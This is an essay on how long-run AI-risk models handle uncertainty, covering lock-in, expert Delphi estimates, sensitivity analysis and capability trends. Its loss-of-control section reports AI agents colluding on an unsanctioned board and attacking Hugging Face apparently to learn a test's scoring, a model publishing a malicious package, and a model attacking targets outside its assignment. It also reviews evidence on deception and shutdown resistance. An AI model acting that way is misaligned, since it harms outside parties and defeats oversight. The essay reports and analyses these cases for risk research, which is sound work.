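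In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats improving the futures in which humanity survives as a separate goal from preventing extinction. The simplest way to combine the two goals is to multiply the chance of survival by the value of the world that survives. Suppose a strict global authority gives a 95 percent chance of survival but leads to a world worth 0.3, on a scale where the best possible future is 1, while a looser arrangement gives a 75 percent chance of survival and a world worth 0.6. The authority's extinction risk is a fifth of the looser arrangement's, but its expected value is 0.29, compared with 0.45.

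If life under an order is worse than nonexistence, a low hazard makes the outcome worse, because the suffering lasts longer. The values assigned to outcomes in such comparisons are ethical judgments that no simulation can supply. But a ranking by risk alone also relies on an ethical judgment, because it treats every surviving world as equally good.

### The value of keeping choices open

If people can't yet tell a good permanent order from a bad one, they have a reason to wait. Suppose the constitution a government would lock in today has a 60 percent chance of being the right one. Suppose also that waiting carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, but that people will learn which constitution is right if they avoid one. Waiting then has a 90 percent chance of success. If what people learn is right only 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, or 72 percent, which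 is still better than 60 percent.

Locking in now is better only if the risk from waiting exceeds a break-even level. That level is $1 - 0.6$, or 40 percent, if learning is perfect, and $1 - 0.6/0.8$, or 25 percent, if learning is right 80 percent of the time.

One risk of waiting is that somebody else imposes a permanent order first. If that chance is 15 percent, on top of the 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and the imposed order is always wrong, waiting with imperfect learning is only as good as locking in now. Two governments that each fear the other's constitution could therefore both rush to lock in their own, even if both would prefer to wait.

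This calculation assumes that a wrong constitution and a catastrophe are equally bad. The next table changes that assumption, giving the right constitution a value of 1 and a catastrophe 0. Learning leads to the right constitution 80 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe while waiting is again 10 percent.

| Value of a wrong constitution | Lock in now | Wait | Break-even risk of waiting |
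|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mediocre) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 11% |
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 25% |
| −1 (much worse) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 67% |

So the case for waiting is strong if a permanent mistake could be terrible, and weak if most permanent orders would be tolerable.

Rulers may not see it this way. MacAskill notes that anyone convinced of their own values may find it reckless to leave the future open to fascists or other opponents. A government that is 95 percent sure its constitution is right would accept at most a 5 percent risk from waiting, even if waiting were certain to reveal the right one. If governments this confident are right only 60 percent of the time, they will often lock in the wrong constitution when they should have waited.

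Waiting also requires some rules. People learn little about what a good society would be if nobody may criticise the present one, or if each generation designs the next to agree with it. They also cannot keep the choice open if the first group to reach other star systems may claim them permanently. Rules that protect open debate or postpone such claims restrict what people can do now so that they have larger choices later.

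Making one of these rules permanent is defensible if it greatly reduces the danger of waiting and is almost certainly right. Suppose a rule halves the risk of catastrophe while waiting, from 10 to 5 percent, but ruins the outcome if the rule is mistaken. It is worth adopting only if the government is more than $0.9/0.95$, or about 95 percent, sure that it is right. A ban on building military AI with a secret loyalty to one person might pass this test because people with very different values would gain from it, but a complete economic or religious constitution would almost certainly fail.

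If people can amend the rule later, a mistake does less harm, so they need less confidence before adopting it. MacAskill suggests that two countries might both benefit from a treaty enforced by AGI, and that the treaty need not last indefinitely. But an end date alone offers little protection, because the powers a government takes to enforce a temporary treaty, such as mass surveillance, could help it reach escape velocity. Somebody outside that government needs to be able to make it give those powers up.

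## How far the results depend on their assumptions

The last section's calculations about waiting and locking in used invented values. Modellers who want to describe the real world need numbers for events that have never happened, and they mostly get them from expert judgment. Gan, for example, fitted the productivity of safety research to a forecasting group's guess.

### What expert estimates can supply

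Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

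The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or worldwide authoritarian lock-in. They did this once assuming no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

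| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, the average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, five risks stayed above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

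A Delphi study can clear up misunderstandings between experts and keep one expert's fame from swaying the group. It also collects the experts' reasons, which help a modeller decide which variables should influence which others. It can't turn opinions into measured frequencies, and Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of beliefs.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement among the experts, most of all about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the average estimate for a five-year period is 20 percent. If that is the true risk in every period, total risk over 25 years is 67 percent. But the same average could come from four fifths of the experts saying 5 percent and one fifth saying 80 percent. If each group's chance of being right equals its share of the experts, total risk over 25 years is only 38 percent, because there is an 80 percent chance that the lower estimate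 is correct. A modeller therefore needs the individual answers as well as the average.

Few of these figures can be used directly in a long-run model. A country can recover from a $100 billion loss, so the study's catastrophes need not be irreversible. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger disasters, with at least 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Different definitions explain part of the gap between those estimates and the study's, but the respondents also differ. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

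The safeguards are also too vague to represent a governance regime. The researchers deliberately kept the description short, so one expert may have imagined licensing and another voluntary audits. The fall from 21.5 to 12 percent therefore doesn't measure what any particular policy would achieve.

### Catastrophes nobody has listed

Experts can rate only the dangers that someone has listed. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list all the possible events. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like. Frontier AI, by contrast, may cause some harms that nobody has thought of.

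Under one proposal, one group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group, drawn from insurance, estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate the expected losses from a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given a specific wind speed. Keeping the groups apart makes sense, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge its probability.

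Suppose the true hazard is 1 percent a year, but the scenarios anyone has imagined account for only 60 percent of it. A model built on those scenarios would put the total risk over fifty years at 26 percent, when the real figure is 39 percent. Adding scenarios would shrink this error, but nobody can tell how much of the hazard the model still leaves out. Carpenter and colleagues also expect their method to restrain excessive pessimism, since a vague fear may look less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

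### Evidence for loss of control

Many long-run models assume that AI systems could escape human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make this possible. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They then repeated these judgments using a stricter standard and a more generous one.

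| Property | Strict reading | Reviewers' rating | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously towards goals | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
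| Exploiting flaws in its reward | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of its own situation | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations. It isn't a probability, so a modeller can't convert it into a hazard rate.

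The main limitation is a lack of realism. In many of the studies, researchers put an AI model in an artificial crisis or told it to pursue a goal at all costs, so the model may have been playing a role. No study got the top mark for real-world relevance. Better studies may not fix this problem for the most dangerous abilities, since nobody could responsibly let an AI try to copy itself across the internet.

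Properties with the same label can also have different amounts of evidence behind them. Learning the wrong goal and strategic deception get the same rating, but the first is based on one study, which the reviewers suspect may show only erratic behaviour, and the second on seven assessments. The evidence for separate properties also isn't fully independent. The two papers that provide all the evidence on resisting shutdown also provide two of the four stronger positive results on deception.

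Although the review appeared in October 2026, it covers AI systems only up to the middle of 2025. Several incidents since then involved real targets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI found a week later that its own agents had probably carried it out. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, its model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

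A test by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that models can misbehave without being asked to. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent. However, the attacks were entirely simulated.

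Together, these cases make it much harder to dismiss unauthorized action as something that happens only in laboratory tests. They are weaker evidence for the kind of loss of control the review examines, in which an AI seeks power and resists correction. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, which resembles exploiting a flawed reward. The developers could also still stop their systems once they knew what was happening.

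The incidents are a reason to include a route from misbehaviour to real harm in a simulation, but they don't establish how often this happens. If companies run ten times as many agents next year and see ten times as many break-ins, the agents may be behaving exactly as before.

### Scenarios in which nobody fights back

A model can be realistic about AI but make unrealistic assumptions about how people behave. *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, including one by Kasirzadeh. In these scenarios, each loss makes the next more likely, and the public does not resist. The paper argues that history gives little reason to expect such passivity. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the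 use of AI in 2023.

The criticism is aimed at written scenarios, but it applies to some simulations as well. In Sahoo's model, the human capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks by up to 17 percent a year, and nobody objects. Suppose instead that a backlash grows with the capacity already lost. If $C$ is the remaining capacity, starting at 1, and $m$ the strength of the backlash, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -\bigl(0.17 - m(1 - C)\bigr)\,C.$$

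If $m$ is below 0.17, capacity still disappears. Capacity levels off at 15 percent of its original value if $m$ is 0.2, and at 66 percent if $m$ is 0.5. The long-run result therefore depends on $m$, which Sahoo's equation implicitly sets to zero.

Past examples don't show that the backlash will be strong enough. The paper accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Strikes also work because employers need workers, and governments have usually needed soldiers and taxpayers. Saeri and colleagues cite the argument that these checks on power may weaken as AI replaces human labour. If they do, the past is a poor guide to $m$, which could fall when people have the most reason to resist.

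The paper also assumes that the United States, China and the European Union will follow different paths. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of losing control of its institutions to AI, the chance of all three losing control would be only 12.5 percent. In a model with a single world government, the risk of worldwide loss would be 50 percent. But assuming independence may be too optimistic, because one bloc's AI could spread to the others or defeat them.

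People may also react to AI before it arrives, and few long-run models account for how their own predictions could influence those reactions. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, because customers withdraw their money. Similarly, a widely read simulation of an AI race could persuade a government to start racing, or alarm it into signing a treaty.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that regulation often moves harm elsewhere, because companies redesign or relocate their work to avoid the rules. If a rule covers 80 percent of dangerous development and halves the hazard there, the overall hazard falls by 40 percent. But if 30 percent of the covered work moves outside the rule's reach, the reduction is only 28 percent. If that work also becomes 50 percent more dangerous because nobody monitors it, the reduction is 16 percent.

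### Precise numbers for vague ideas

To put a backlash into an equation, a modeller has to give it a number. Critics of system dynamics object that this makes a poorly understood idea look settled. The AI Safety Camp model, for instance, puts public grievance on a scale from 0 to 1 that has no units. One team might score the public mood at 0.4 and another might score the same mood at 0.2. If regulation rises in proportion to grievance, the second score would produce half as much regulation.

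The AI Safety Camp team reported the opposite experience. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they hadn't examined once they had to make them exact enough to calculate with, and they became aware of more things they didn't know as they worked. In their view, an honest model describes one part of something larger, and making it precise reveals the limits of what is known.

Both sides can be right, because one is talking about the modellers, who have to confront every arbitrary choice, and the other about readers, most of whom see only a smooth curve. Rounding the results helps readers a little. Publishing the discarded versions of the model and the choices that were hardest to defend helps more, because readers can then also learn what the modellers learned from building it.

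### A clock that runs at the wrong speed

Some well-measured numbers go out of date. METR estimates the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Suppose a modeller starts from AI that can do 16-hour tasks and wants to know when it will manage 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work. The task length has to double seven times.

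| Period used to measure the trend | Doubling time | Wait for year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

The longest period has the most data, but the shortest is the most recent, so neither is clearly better. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut alone delays the date by only about a month at the fastest rate, so the choice of period matters far more. All three dates are also extrapolations, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours.

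Treaties and elections don't keep pace with AI, so a wrong growth rate would do more than shift the dates, which is all it does in EleutherAI's model. During three years of negotiations, the length of tasks AI can complete would double between five and six times at the slowest of METR's rates, and about twelve times at the fastest. In a model calibrated on the slow trend, negotiators would therefore be regulating a much less capable technology than in one calibrated on the fast trend.

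The wrong rate can even reverse a model's conclusion. In the earlier example where regulation responded twice as fast as capability grew, capability levelled off at 0.4, well short of the AGI mark of 1. If AI progress became twice as fast while regulation stayed the same, capability would pass the AGI mark after four years and never level off.

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress, which is some reassurance about this case. But with the same starting values, capability would eventually pass the AGI mark even if progress became just over 1.6 times as fast.

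### Four ways to cope

When researchers don't know a number precisely, one method they can use is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the assumptions to see how much the result changes. In the earlier example of a world that switches between an agreement and a race, the total risk over a century was 55 percent. Halving or doubling one number at a time changes that risk as follows.

| Assumption | Total risk if halved | Total risk if doubled |
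|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard while racing | 37% | 77% |
| Yearly chance that the agreement collapses | 43% | 67% |
| Yearly hazard under the agreement | 52% | 61% |

If all three numbers are about equally uncertain, a researcher with money for only one investigation should therefore study the danger of racing. EleutherAI and Sytsma varied many parameters at once, Gan tried ten sets of assumptions, and Sahoo tested three rates of erosion. The AI Safety Camp team left such tests for later.

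Varying a model's numbers can't reveal a missing term, such as the recovery that Sahoo's equation leaves out. To find such errors, researchers have to compare models with different structures. Suppose two models both put today's hazard at 1 percent a year, but one keeps it there and the other halves it every ten years. The models still nearly agree after a decade, which is probably as long as anyone will check them, with total risk at 9.5 percent in the first and 7 percent in the second. After a century, total risk is 63 percent in the first and 13 percent in the second.

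Bostrom worked through a series of models of when to launch superintelligence, and Sytsma compared four combinations of investment speed and hardware supply. Both exercises are useful, but an author tends to overlook the same things in each model, so comparing the work of separate teams reveals more. For example, Tan disagrees with Roussel's group about whether fear of catastrophe can deter a race, largely because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits.

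Robust Decision Making starts from the policy. The analyst runs each policy through many possible futures and looks for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presented the method as an alternative to planning around a single best-estimate future.

Suppose policy A leaves a total risk of 5 percent if safety research works well and 60 percent if it works badly, while policy B leaves 15 and 30 percent respectively. A planner who is fairly sure that the research will work chooses A. A planner who has no idea may prefer B, because its worst case is 30 percent rather than 60. A has the lower expected risk only if the chance that research works badly is below 25 percent, so disagreement about that chance affects the comparison only when the estimates fall on different sides of 25 percent. If two experts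 put the chance at 5 and 20 percent, A has the lower expected risk under both estimates.

Doing tolerably well in most futures is a dangerous standard when failure is permanent. A policy that works in 95 of 100 runs and ends in extinction in the other five may be worse than one with mediocre results in all of them. The analyst still has to decide which futures to include, so this approach also leaves out catastrophes that nobody imagined.

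The forum post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* recommends methods of this kind, but its author had not yet seen computational exploratory modelling applied to AI. Gan comes close to such modelling by comparing rules under ten sets of assumptions. In that comparison, minimum shares proved more reliable than the risk ceiling.

Finally, researchers can *test short-term predictions*. Suppose one version of a model predicts that audits will find misbehaviour in 3 percent of tasks next year and another predicts 5 percent. Among 1,000 audited tasks, that means about 30 cases or about 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Auditors would have to use the same tools and standards throughout, because a better audit could find more misbehaviour even if behaviour had not worsened.

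Writing predictions down before seeing the data makes a result easier to trust. Fernández Domingos and Han did this for their race experiment, and both of their main predictions failed, so readers can trust that part of the result. EleutherAI checked its model against existing data, which is a much easier test to pass.

The Delphi estimates can be checked against events in September 2030. With no new safeguards, the experts' averages imply at least two catastrophes by then across the 24 categories, although one event could count in several. If none has happened, the estimates will look too high, but how much too high depends on how the risks are connected. The probability of no catastrophe would have been at most 11 percent if the 24 risks were independent, but could have been as high as 79 percent if the same few events would cause most of the catastrophes.
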